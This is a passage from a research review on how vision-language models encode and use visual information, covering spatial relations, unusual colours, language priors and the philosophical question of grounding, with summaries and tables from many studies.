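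In every row, accuracy was higher from the vectors than from the answers, and the gap was larger for shapes without names. Reasoning in words lowered accuracy on the squiggles by 19 points because the model had to describe shapes it had no words for and often got them wrong. The logit lens showed the difference between named and unnamed shapes inside Gemma 3 12B. For a patch of a star, the closest word changed from unrelated words to "triangle" and "pointed" and then to "star" in the last third of the layers. For a patch of a squiggle, the closest word was "legs".

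Shahgir and colleagues then taught two small models names for the squiggles, using single pictures so that the models got no practice at comparing two. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy at matching the squiggles rose from 29.0% to 86.0% with names of ordinary objects, 70.2% with people's names and 62.8% with random strings. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 50.5%, 41.0% and 65.1%, respectively. The names added no visual information, so the gains came from giving the models a way to use what they already encoded.

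Training on the matching task itself worked even better. After training on 1,000 pairs of squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B matched 98.7% of new squiggles and 99.4% of simple mazes, a kind of shape it had not trained on. It improved by 16 points on faces and 10.7 on parts of objects, but reached only 62.8% on the most complex mazes. The words that the logit lens decoded for different squiggles were less distinct than after training with ordinary names, yet accuracy was higher, so the model had probably learned to compare the pictures without naming what was in them.

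This is good evidence for the unused-information account in Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and, on parts of objects, the larger InternVL3.5 models. The tasks don't test spatial relations, but merged black squares in a grid are also shapes without names, and a model that can't describe them may fail to use what it sees for the same reason.

The order of the question and the image affects what the visual tokens encode. In most VLMs the image comes first, so the visual tokens can't depend on what the user asks. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the question first in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The images showed a few coloured shapes, and one of the questions was which shapes were above the green square. In the middle and late layers, a probe on a shape's visual tokens could tell whether the question was about that shape.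 With no text before the image, or with only a description of the shapes, the probe did no better than chance, so its success depended on the question.

The models also used this mark. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 99% of the spatial questions correctly, but when Song and colleagues removed the mark from the correct shape and added it to another, the model chose the other shape almost every time. Marks extracted from the drawn shapes also worked on photographs. So on simple scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B encodes and uses spatial relations. Asking about shape or colour also strengthened that attribute in the visual tokens. An expectation in the question could therefore influence how a model represents an image that follows it, which would make encoding loss and prior override harder to tell apart.

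Shanbhag, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, describe a more passive role for the image in PaliGemma-3B. They copied image vectors from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and found that the output barely changed, while copying text vectors the same way changed it completely. They conclude that the image vectors stay much the same from layer to layer. But by layer 15 of 18, the model may have already extracted the image information its answer depends on, so replacing the image vectors there would have little effect whatever they contained. They also tested only 100 to 200 pictures with a single question.

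### Whether the prior overrides it

According to the prior-override account, a model has the visual information but answers from expectation. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, using ten models and 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. They used the logit lens to follow the scores of the pictured colour ("blue") and the usual colour ("yellow") through the layers, and counted a failure if the usual colour scored higher at the last layer. The pictured colour scored higher in 58% of the pictures for InternVL2-8B, 75% for Qwen2-VL-7B and 96% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The rate was higher in larger versions of the weaker models, at 87% for InternVL2-26B and 96% for Qwen2-VL-72B.

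They then compared failures with successes, partly by measuring the distance between a model's vectors for the blue banana and for an ordinary yellow one. On average, this distance was between 0.81 and 1.20 times as large in successes as in failures, so the models registered the unusual colour about as strongly when they went on to favour "yellow" as when they did not. Probes could read the colour almost equally well in both groups, and the strength of the encoding predicted the outcome for individual pictures barely better than chance (0.528, where 0.5 is guessing). For colour, these results are evidence against encoding loss as the explanation for the failures in all ten models.

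Some of the "yellow" cases may not have been wrong answers, though. InternVL2-8B's accuracy on 293 of the same pictures was 83.6%, compared with 58% when measured by comparing the two words' scores. If many of the failures were correct answers, it is less surprising that the two groups looked alike. The paper's strongest predictor of success is also close to circular. Across the seven smaller models, the gap between the two scores at the last layer had a 0.847 correlation with how often "blue" won, but "blue" wins exactly when that gap is positive.

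In the patching experiment, copying all the vectors at one layer from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run changed the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in 60 to 84% of cases across nine models. Copying only the last token's vector, the usual method for language models, changed it in at most 1%. Almost all the effect came from the image tokens, except in Qwen2-VL-7B, where they accounted for 70%.

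Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take this as causal support for their account, but it provides little evidence about priors. The copied vectors come from a picture of a yellow banana, so both the new vectors and the model's expectation favour "yellow". The experiment therefore shows that the image tokens carry the colour to the answer, but not that an expectation overrode them. The researchers also point out that no patch changed an answer from "yellow" to "blue", but neither the copied picture nor the prior favoured "blue".

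Trying to strengthen the visual signal directly had small effects. The researchers added the average difference between the vectors for unusual and ordinary pictures to the vectors at every token. At the best layers, this raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 points in the three models they tried. In InternVL2-8B, it worked at layer 3 but made almost no difference at layer 26, where "blue" usually overtakes "yellow". If the models had a clear visual signal and lost it to the prior in late layers, a boost near the point of decision should help more. The comparison of failures and successes therefore remains the best evidence here for prior override, and it applies to colour.

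Models may be able to answer some kinds of question with little help from the image. Gupta and colleagues divided questions about photographs into operations, such as selecting an object, checking a property or choosing between two alternatives. They replaced the vectors of the relevant object in Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the average of all the image vectors, one layer at a time, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. At the most sensitive layer, it typically fell by about two thirds for questions that ask whether something is true of an object. It fell by about a fifth for questions that narrow down objects by an attribute, such as "Is the bottle that is made of glass open or closed?", and by about a quarter for questions with two alternatives, such as "Is the chain black or yellow?". The model answered 89 to 90% of the last two kinds correctly.

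Gupta and colleagues conclude that language patterns dominate both kinds of question. Their other evidence is that when the photograph was grey or pure noise, the model kept 66.4% of its accuracy on the first kind and 51.1% on the second, or about 60% and 46% of questions correct. Guessing between two alternatives gives 50%, so the 46% is no evidence of a useful prior, though the 60% may reflect a modest one. The object's own vectors may also matter less in these questions because nearby patches contain some of the same information.

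The spatial results are different. The model got only 44.8% of questions that involve a relation right, the lowest of any operation, and replacing the object's vectors hurt slightly more when the model's answer was wrong than when it was right. Blocking the answer token's attention to the object produced the same pattern more strongly. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as the model focusing on the object instead of working out the relation. However, the effects are small, and a correct answer to which the model already gave a low probability may be easier to disturb. Under either explanation, the errors depended on the image, so they do not fit prior override.

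On questions with a single spatial relation, such as whether a cat is behind a laptop, errors were linked more closely to how the model processes the object's own tokens, so the problem arises earlier, when the model encodes position. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed neither the object-selection pattern nor the relation pattern. Its tokens for an object also differed much less from the rest of the image than Qwen2.5-VL-3B's did (0.025 against 0.106 on the researchers' measure). Some spatial detail may therefore be faint in LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens, even though Li and colleagues could recover left and right from a CLIP encoder's patches.

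## Where the priors come from and what visual training adds

To find where visual priors come from, Han and colleagues measured how much different kinds of text contribute to a model's later performance on visual tasks. They trained language models on different text, joined each one to the same vision encoder, gave them all the same image training and compared their scores on 16 benchmarks of questions about images. Because only the text varied and each setting had one run, any difference between two models must come from the text or from chance.

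The benchmarks fall into four groups: general questions about a picture, questions that need outside knowledge, questions about text and charts, and "vision-centric" questions, which include counting and spatial ones. Across 105 models with 3 billion parameters, those that did well on general questions tended to do well on text and charts (a rank correlation of 0.37), and those that did well on knowledge questions tended to do well on vision-centric ones (0.33). Correlations between groups from different pairs were very weak or slightly negative. Han and colleagues conclude that the visual prior has a perceptual part and a reasoning part. The evidence for this split is fairly weak, because a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about a seventh of the variation in the rankings.

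To find out which text contributes to each part, they trained 16 models on one source each. The models that scored best on vision-centric questions had trained on code, mathematics and academic writing, or on texts about subjects such as art and food. Scores kept rising until reasoning text (code, maths and science problems) made up 75% of the mix. Text that names or describes visible things helped in small amounts and then added little. This is surprising for spatial questions, because descriptions of spatial arrangement are common in literature (27.9% of passages) and rare in code (2.4%). The sources of the perceptual part were harder to identify. Ordinary web pages gave the best scores on general questions and on text and charts, and no narrower source helped consistently.

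The link between reasoning text and spatial skill looks weaker at a larger scale. Han and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, one with a mix suited to language tasks and one with more reasoning text. The model with more reasoning text scored 2.7 points higher on general questions but only 0.3 points higher on vision-centric ones (46.6% against 46.3%), although their account predicts a larger gain on vision-centric questions.

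Perception depended more on the later stages. Scores on reasoning-heavy questions rose with the share of reasoning text for all three vision encoders the researchers used, while scores on perceptual questions followed a different pattern for each encoder. Removing perception questions from the image training lowered scores on general questions and on text and charts the most.

Language models that have never trained on images also have some visual structure that a prompt can bring out. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, compared Qwen3-32B, a text-only model, with DINOv2, a vision encoder that learned from images alone. They used 1,024 captioned images. For each one they found the k captions that Qwen3 represents most similarly to its caption, and the k images that DINOv2 represents most similarly to the image, and measured the overlap:

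alignment = (1/n) Σ |N_text(i) ∩ N_image(i)| / k

An example contributes 0.4 to the alignment score if four of its ten nearest captions belong to its ten nearest images. Asking Qwen3 to imagine seeing what the caption describes raised the alignment, but only when the model first wrote a continuation and the researchers averaged its vectors over the new words. Removing the sensory words from the continuation lowered the alignment, as did adding random visual words to the caption. The model was therefore filling in plausible details of the scene. The visual prompt raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, only from 64.8% to 67.1% on 2,334 yes-or-no questions that it answered from captions.

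### A head start and a shortcut

A prior of this kind reduces how much a model has to learn from images. If the model already represents what "under" means and how it differs from "on", it only has to learn which patterns in the visual tokens go with the word. Otherwise, it would also have to learn the relation from the images.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the same knowledge limits what a model learns from images, because one that can already guess most of the training answers loses little by ignoring the image.

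Han and colleagues also tried a training trick, blind visual instruction tuning, that shows both effects. The model first trains on the questions and answers from the visual training set with the images removed, and then trains on the same kind of data with the images. These are the scores of the two larger models in percent, without and then with the blind stage:

| Text mix | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric |
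|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to language tasks | 46.9 → 48.2 | 28.4 → 30.3 | 21.5 → 20.8 | 46.3 → 47.0 |
| More reasoning text | 49.6 → 50.9 | 29.0 → 31.3 | 23.6 → 22.6 | 46.6 → 47.3 |

Han and colleagues give two reasons for the gains. The model learns the format of the task before it has to deal with images, and it learns to answer from what it already knows. The second reason fits the pattern better, because scores rose most on knowledge questions and fell on questions about text and charts, which are hard to guess. The gain of 0.7 points on vision-centric questions could come from either. Testing the finished models without images would help separate the two explanations, since better guessing would raise those scores too.

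They advise against making the trick standard practice, because a model should notice that an image is missing. Even ordinary training with the correct images made this problem worse in the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues.

### Language models and their image-trained versions

If images teach a model something general about space, the image-trained version should beat the original language model even when both receive only text. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* makes this comparison with 3,892 questions about written scene descriptions, most of them multiple-choice. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 45.45% and its language-only counterpart, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 42.57%, compared with 27.3% for guessing and 74.4% for people.

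Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, used a narrower task. The model reads that it sees one object, turns by some multiple of 90 degrees, sees another, and so on. It then has to name what it sees after the last turn, or answer "unknown" if it has not faced that way before. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the language model first and the image-trained version second:

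| Language model and its image-trained version | Scene descriptions, direct answer | Scene descriptions, after reasoning | Rotation, direct answer | Rotation, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.7 → 38.7 | 42.3 → 43.7 | 33.7 → 48.4 | 44.8 → 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.9 → 42.1 | 45.0 → 45.7 | 41.0 → 59.2 | 52.1 → 63.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | – | 53.1 → 70.0 | 58.0 → 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 41.9 → 48.7 | – |
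| Qwen2.5-32B | – | – | 72.8 → 59.8 | – |

Yang, Jian and colleagues write that image-trained models consistently do better, but Qwen2.5-32B beat its image-trained version by 13 points, and Qwen3-4B slightly beat its own when both could reason first. On the scene descriptions, reasoning cut the advantage of the image-trained models to between 0.6 and 1.4 points, so the language models could mostly make up for their lack of image training by reasoning.

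The largest gap, at 32 billion parameters, may be partly due to the model reaching the 1,024-token limit on reasoning before it finished. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B fell from 81.3% on two turns to 39.3% on five, below the 56.2% it scored on five turns without reasoning.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B's lead over Qwen2.5-72B on the scene descriptions doesn't come from better geometry. It led by about 5 points on navigation questions but by only 0.2 on the group covering viewpoint changes and mental rotation, and the two models had the same score on viewpoint changes alone (48.43%). About a quarter of the lead comes from counting objects across views and judging room layouts. Qwen2.5-72B scored 17.94% on the counting, below the 25% expected from guessing, and 15.00% on the layouts. Llama-3.1-8B, an unrelated model, had the same two scores, so both models probably gave the same option every time.

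The descriptions may also favour the image-trained Qwen models. For part of the benchmark, a Qwen-VL model wrote both the scene descriptions and the questions, so the wording may be closer to what those models learned in training.

On tasks that use grid coordinates, however, Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026) found no clear relation between visual training and scores. One task in their paper, *Grid Spatial Understanding*, asked models to turn paths such as (0,0), (2,0), (2,1) into directions such as "right 2, forward 1". With directions fixed to the grid, Qwen-7B described 76% of paths correctly and its image-trained version 44%. The 32B pair scored 58% and 12%. But when the 32B models had to say where one object was relative to another, the image-trained version scored 50.8 against 27.3 on a measure of how many spatial terms were right.

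Each of these tests had only 100 items, so a score near 50% could be off by about 10 points. The gaps for Qwen are larger than that, but they don't all go in the same direction. Mistral-7B scored 59% on the paths and Pixtral 87%, but the two aren't a true pair because Pixtral has 12 billion parameters and a different language model. Gemini 3 Pro solved all the navigation tasks, so we can't learn much about the strongest models from that test.

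Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, also found no effect of visual training when they gave Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-32B the SPaRC puzzle boards as text. Scores were low (Qwen3-32B solved 10.6% of 500 puzzles in the step-by-step version), so a difference of less than about 4 points would be hard to detect. When given the boards as images, Qwen3-VL-32B solved 2.8%.

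These tests probably disagree partly because they use different kinds of text. Scene descriptions resemble the many captions used in visual training, whereas coordinate lists resemble the mathematics and code that a language model has already learned. Visual training also adds text and further tuning, so the released models differ in more than their exposure to images. Neither explanation accounts for the rotation test, where visual training improved the Qwen3 models' results and worsened those of Qwen2.5-32B.

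### Real images or blank padding

In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models from scratch at six sizes, giving both models in a pair the same text in the same order and keeping all settings the same. Each model was trained on 325 billion tokens, of which 75 billion came from material with images. One model in each pair received the images, while the other received a blank placeholder for every image patch.

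The images helped the models predict the accompanying text, and the benefit grew with the training budget. Blanking the images raised the prediction loss on that text by about 3% at the smallest budget and 8% at the largest. On plain text, the loss never changed by more than about 0.1%.

Wu and colleagues then gave both models 15 spatial benchmarks in text only. At the largest size, the model trained with images scored 44.25% and the one trained without them scored 39.87%. At the smallest, the scores were 15.41% and 15.10%. The gap didn't grow steadily with size, since it was 3.6 points at the second-smallest size and about 1.2 at two of the larger ones.

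The 4.4-point gap at the end of the largest run is also larger than what the images typically added. Averaged over that run, the gain was 5.2 points for planning with blocks, 3.0 for navigation and 2.9 for locating objects, and within 0.6 points of zero for spatial relations, geometry and physical common sense. The average across all six groups was about 2 points. Even so, this is the best evidence that images teach a model something it can use on text. The gains were most consistent on tasks where the model has to keep track of an arrangement as it changes. Images hardly helped on average when the model had to state how two things are placed relative to each other, which is what most of the tests in this report measure.

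Wu and colleagues trained their models on images from the start, without a separate vision encoder. Most VLMs add images to an already trained language model, so their language side could learn less from the images.

### Picturing a scene from words

Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, tested the more common kind of vision-language model, which starts as a language model and is then trained on images. The task was to count the rectangles and trapeziums in a drawing, either from the finished image or from Python code that draws the lines in shuffled order. They compared two language models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral Nemo, with the vision-language models built from them, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral. The vision-language models did far better with the drawing than with the code, but from the code they did about as badly as the original language models.

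Singh and colleagues describe the task as one that requires visualization, but it can also be solved with arithmetic. In their example, two adjoining sides run along (77.98, 1.54) and (−1.03, 51.99). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives about −0.3, close enough to zero for a right angle. For two sides of the trapezium, the same sum is about 725, so those sides are not perpendicular. The test therefore shows that visual training did not make this problem easier to solve from text, but it doesn't show whether the models tried to picture anything.

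Measurements inside the models are consistent with the scores. Singh and colleagues trained some probes to read the number of each shape from the models' vectors for the code, and others to match those vectors to DINOv2's vectors for the drawing. Both kinds worked about equally well on the image-trained models and the language models, and much better on both than on a model with random weights. The probes therefore detect something the models learned, so the lack of a difference between the pairs isn't just a failure of the method.

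A different kind of training did help. Singh and colleagues made a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained it, given only the code, to reproduce the internal vectors that the original model computes from the drawing. Neither copy received the counting question or the answers. With h_S as the copy's vector at a layer, h_T as the original's, L layers and d numbers in each vector, the training minimises

loss = (1 / Ld) Σ ‖h_S − h_T‖²

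after scaling each vector to length 1. The copy trained on scenes with up to four shapes, and it then counted better from code than the untrained models, even in scenes with up to eight. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples. Some of the improvement may come from practice with this kind of code, and training a copy on vectors from the wrong drawings would show how much. The task is also a single artificial one.

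Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They took the average difference between a model's vectors for text and its vectors for images, scaled it to length 1 to get a direction v, and removed that direction while the model answered questions in text:

h ← h − α (h · v) v

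Setting α = 1 removes the component of the vector h along v. In Chameleon-7B, an early model trained on images and text together, this lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on following directions given in words and raised it by 5.6 points on evaluating true-or-false expressions.

The controls for this result are good. None of 101 random directions had as large an effect. Removing other directions that accounted for as much of the vectors' length made almost no difference between the two kinds of task (−1.9 points, against 15.2 for the real direction in the same comparison). But the result varies across the ten models. Qwen3-VL-8B became barely worse at following directions, and the evidence for that model comes from a task about coloured objects. In BAGEL, which also generates images, removing the direction lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 53.6 points. In Chameleon-30B, the usual method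 of computing the direction found nothing, and the researchers had to recompute it from real images.

The controls are weaker on whether visual training created the direction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed Chameleon-7B's direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, and accuracy on following directions fell by only 2.0 points. They conclude that visual training introduced the direction. But Chameleon was trained from scratch, so its vectors and LLaMA-7B's have no common coordinates. Removing Chameleon's direction would therefore have little effect on LLaMA-7B even if LLaMA-7B had an equivalent direction of its own.

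The Qwen models allow a fairer test, because the image-trained versions started from the text-only ones. Removing the direction from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B lowered scores on spatial tasks by 18.5 points more than on symbolic ones. For the text-only Qwen3-8B the difference was about 34 points, compared with 30 in the image-trained version, though in the text-only model the removal also lowered scores on every task by about 5 points. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' figures for the 8B pair, visual training made the existing structure cleaner but not stronger, although they say it did both. This fits the shape-counting result, in which Qwen2.5 had as much visual structure before its image training as after it.

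## Whether perception in these models is grounded

Visual structure in a model trained only on text raises the older question of whether the model's words are about anything outside text. People answering that question use "grounded" in several senses, and a model can be grounded in one sense but not another.

### What words refer to

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) asks how the symbols in a computer program could have meaning of their own, and not only for the people who read them. Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. An adult who speaks another language might manage it, with difficulty, by using that language and experience of the world. Someone trying to learn a first language this way would only go from one meaningless string to the next.

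Harnad's solution relies on two kinds of representation that are not symbols. Iconic representations are internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses, which let a person judge how alike two horses look. Categorical representations keep only the features that separate horses from everything a person might confuse with them, which lets a person name a horse. He thought neural networks could learn these features. But he rejected the idea that attaching sensors to a symbol system is enough, because picking out the things that symbols refer to is most of the problem.

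A VLM fits parts of both descriptions. It is a language model with an image network attached, but the image network learned its features, usually by matching pictures to captions. Harnad also treats telling things apart as independent of naming them, and people can do the first without the second. This distinction fits how Qwen3-VL-8B handled invented squiggles, which it could tell apart internally but often couldn't match in its answers.

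Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply a similar argument to language models. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of things that speakers intend to communicate. These intentions are about things outside language, so a system that sees only the expressions has no way to learn which intention goes with which expression. In their thought experiment, a clever octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the two people using it. It can keep up small talk, and when the other person sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can get by with vague praise. But it can't help her when she needs a weapon against a bear and has only some sticks, because it has never connected words to the things they name. Later language models often do give plausible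 answers to such questions. That counts against the prediction, although Bender and Koller could still deny that the answers mean anything to the model.

Bender and Koller's argument covers only part of a VLM's training. They say it would be unfair to ask a model how many dogs in a picture are jumping if it had been trained on English text and a large collection of photos with nothing linking the two. Captioned images supply that link, and Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from them. The two also warn that how often words appear may not match how often the things they describe occur, and give four-legged dogs as an example.

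Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, separate five things that researchers call grounding:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it stands for, as the word "Paris" connects to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to sensations and movements, such as "football" to the sight of a pitch.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
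- Communicative grounding is what two speakers do to make sure they understand each other.
- Epistemic grounding connects expressions to a store of facts, such as a database.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. The final version (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The second condition makes error possible. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't be wrong about fire, because nothing gave it the function of indicating fire.

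On this account, a model trained only on text can be grounded. The text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it, and fine-tuning that rewards true answers selects for internal states that track the facts. Image input is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. The 2023 version counts CLIP as a poor candidate because its training only matches image vectors to caption vectors. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model with pixel input "still needs the right learning history" to represent more than patterns of pixels. A VLM fine-tuned to answer questions about pictures accurately could have that history.

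Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, objected that the conditions are too easy to meet, because engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller until those states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they do not claim that such content amounts to understanding.

Harnad, who admits that he only skimmed their paper, rejected their account for another reason. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings, he says that people can learn most words through other words, but only after learning about 1,000 by recognising and handling the things they name. A VLM meets the recognition requirement to some extent. Models that control robots have a stronger claim to meeting both requirements, and Coelho Mollo and Millière now also consider them the most interesting cases.

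A VLM could meet the two conditions and still answer a question about a particular picture without checking it, because a general expectation about where cups are also carries information about the world. Similarly, someone who says "the cup is on the table" without looking refers to a real cup and a real table but lacks evidence for the claim.

### Locating an object

Engineers usually use "visual grounding" in the narrower sense of locating the part of an image that a phrase describes. Many researchers expected this skill to stop models from describing things that aren't there. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit report that later work found no causal link between training models to locate objects and a reduction in these errors.

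A model may also locate objects correctly without using their locations. In the test by Hoehing and colleagues, GPT-4o drew correct boxes for most of the left-right photographs but still failed most of the matching questions about them.

### Four tests of an answer

If visual grounding means that an answer depends on the relevant content of the image, researchers can test for it by changing the image and by asking the model to use what it saw:

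1. When the relevant part of the image changes, the answer changes to match.
2. When an irrelevant part changes, the answer stays the same.
3. When the image is removed, accuracy falls to chance, or the model declines to answer.
4. The model can use what it saw as a step towards answering a further question.

*Evidence-RL* (2026) separates three sources of a model's answer: relevant evidence in the image, irrelevant context in the image, and the language prior. Removing the image takes away both the evidence and the context, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which of them the model was using.

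Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, ran both tests on seven open models, mainly with POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Without the image, every model's accuracy fell to near chance. But deleting a random 75% of the visual tokens reduced the accuracy of two of the models by only about 3%, so coarse visual information seems to be enough for most of the questions.

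They then took pictures that did contain the object and changed only the object. They painted its exact outline black, painted a black box over it, or had an image generator replace it with something unrelated. These are the shares of "yes" answers, in percent, for the six models that went through all three changes:

| Model | Original picture | Outline blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
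|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

The last column is the clearest evidence that the models fail the first test, because the correct answer there is "no", although some of the "yes" answers may be right, for example if the picture contained a second chair. The middle columns are weaker evidence, because a black shape with the outline of a baseball glove is still visual evidence of a glove, and a person who saw a black box at the end of a player's arm might also guess that it hid one.

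Lan and colleagues also measured how strongly each model leaned towards "yes":

Δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

Δ fell after every change but stayed well above its value without an image. The models had detected the changes, though their answers often stayed the same, as in the cup example.

Accuracy that falls to chance can also hide a failure. When Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an option, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of the pictures that were mostly noise and Gemma 3 12B for 78%. With no picture at all, neither model ever chose it, and both guessed a definite answer as if they had seen a picture.

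The first two tests require knowing which part of the image is relevant, which isn't always obvious. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) finds relevant regions automatically by altering parts of an image and keeping those that change a model's distribution of answers. With two models as judges, the method found such a region for about 40% of the images. On counting questions it sometimes picked the background, because an edit there can add objects. The paper lists this as a limitation, but an empty stretch of table is evidence about how many cups there are. A more serious problem for testing is that the method defines evidence as whatever a model responds to, so it can't show that the model responds to the right part of the image.

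The second test can't be absolute either. When an object is blurred or hidden, a sensible observer would use its surroundings as evidence. An answer should be independent of the surroundings only when the object is clear.

### Using a fact the model has just reported

Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, designed an experiment around the fourth test. They asked Qwen3.5 models of three sizes about the same picture in separate requests:

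- In the direct condition, the model reports the starting state, for example that there are five chairs.
- In the full condition, the text describes two changes, and the model reports the final state without being told the starting one.
- In the explicit condition, the model gets the picture, the correct starting state and the same two changes.

The main set has 160 sequences from 80 scenes and is about counts. A smaller set of 47 scenes covers relations such as "behind", and the model has to say how the relation changes when the coordinates do. For the relations, Zhang and Lu added a sham condition, in which the prompt contained the correct relation but marked it as irrelevant. These are the shares of correct answers in percent:

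| Condition | 4B model | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, direct | 65.0 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| Counts, full | 27.5 | 35.0 | 58.8 |
| Counts, explicit | 64.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Relations, direct | 74.5 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| Relations, full | 25.5 | 23.4 | 8.5 |
| Relations, explicit | 19.1 | 78.7 | 100.0 |
| Relations, sham | 21.3 | 19.1 | 29.8 |

They define the gap between having a fact and using it as

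G = Σ F(1 − T) / Σ F

where F is 1 if the model reported the starting state correctly and T is 1 if it got the final state right. On counts, G was 64 out of 104 for the 4B model, 50 out of 100 for the 9B model and 11 out of 96 for the 27B model. Supplying the correct count fixed all of these failures for the two larger models and 35 of the 64 for the smallest.

Zhang and Lu conclude that the gap narrows but does not close as models get larger. That holds for counts but not for relations. The 27B model reported the starting relation correctly in 41 of the 47 scenes but the final relation in only 4, so it got the final relation wrong in at least 37 of the 41 scenes where it had the starting one right. Guessing between two opposite relations would have been right about half the time, so the model was probably repeating the old relation or applying the change in the wrong direction.

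The largest model's remaining counting errors are mostly errors of perception. It got the final count wrong in 66 sequences, and in 55 of those it had also misreported the starting count. The 9B model got the final count wrong in 104 sequences, and in 50 of those it had reported the starting count correctly. Failures to use correctly perceived information therefore explain about half of the smaller model's errors and a sixth of the larger one's.

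Two features of the design limit what the rescue shows. First, supplying the starting count makes the picture unnecessary. The 9B model then solved all 160 sequences, including the 60 whose starting count it had misread, so the explicit condition shows that the model can do the arithmetic but gives little evidence of what it represented in the full condition. Second, Zhang and Lu turned off the models' extended reasoning. A model that first wrote down "five chairs" and then worked through the changes would supply its own starting count, which might close much of the gap.

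The sham condition is a good control for a simpler explanation, that the models benefited only from seeing the right word. The two larger models gained far less from a relation marked irrelevant than from the same relation given as the starting state. But wording matters a great deal in these prompts. In a version with no pictures, the 9B and 27B models answered none of 96 questions correctly when the prompt identified the intermediate state only by its number, and all 96 when it explained which state was meant. Zhang and Lu kept the wording fixed in the picture tasks, so differences in wording can't explain the rescue, but the result without pictures shows how easily a prompt can hide a model's ability.

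Larger models have this difficulty too. Their benchmark also pairs a true claim with a false one about the same picture, and a model gets a pair right only if it judges both claims correctly. On claims about the result of a described change, the best of 17 models, GPT-5.4, got 46.0% of pairs right.

Training on the intermediate states made the model better at using evidence but left it overconfident when the picture couldn't settle a question. The untrained 9B model judged 31.6% of these pairs correctly. Training on final answers alone raised this to between 38.7% and 50.7%, depending on the mix of examples, and also training the model to write out the states before and after each change raised it to 68.4%. On questions that combine several views or moments, the trained model got 96.1% of the pairs right but only 45.3% of all the questions. The full set includes questions that the picture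 can't settle, and the model must have missed most of them.

### What a text advantage shows

The argument that these models don't really perceive space usually starts from the gap between their performance on text and on images. Given the same layout in both forms, a model does much better with the text. Proponents conclude that the model can reason about space but doesn't get the layout from the picture, so what it reports about pictures must come from its own expectations.

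The text version of a task often includes information that the model would otherwise have to get from the image. Even where the two versions are equivalent, a lower score on the image version means only that the model gets less from the picture. A short-sighted person reads an eye chart badly, but their answers still depend on the chart. In the room experiment, GPT-5.2 was fairly good at placing objects it had just seen, and knowledge of how rooms are usually arranged would hardly explain that.

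The size of the gap also doesn't show which wrong answers a model gives. If the model is projecting, its errors should cluster on the typical answer, as they did when models counted four legs on five-legged animals, whereas if it is reading the picture poorly, they should scatter. Equal scores with a picture and with a description wouldn't prove grounding either, since a model that guessed from the question alone would get the same score with either or neither.

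A single verdict on a whole model is also too coarse, because a model can pass the tests for one property and fail them for another. GPT-5.2 was much better at judging where objects were than which way they faced. When objects had unusual colours, LLaVA-OneVision-7B nearly always favoured the colour in the picture over the usual one.

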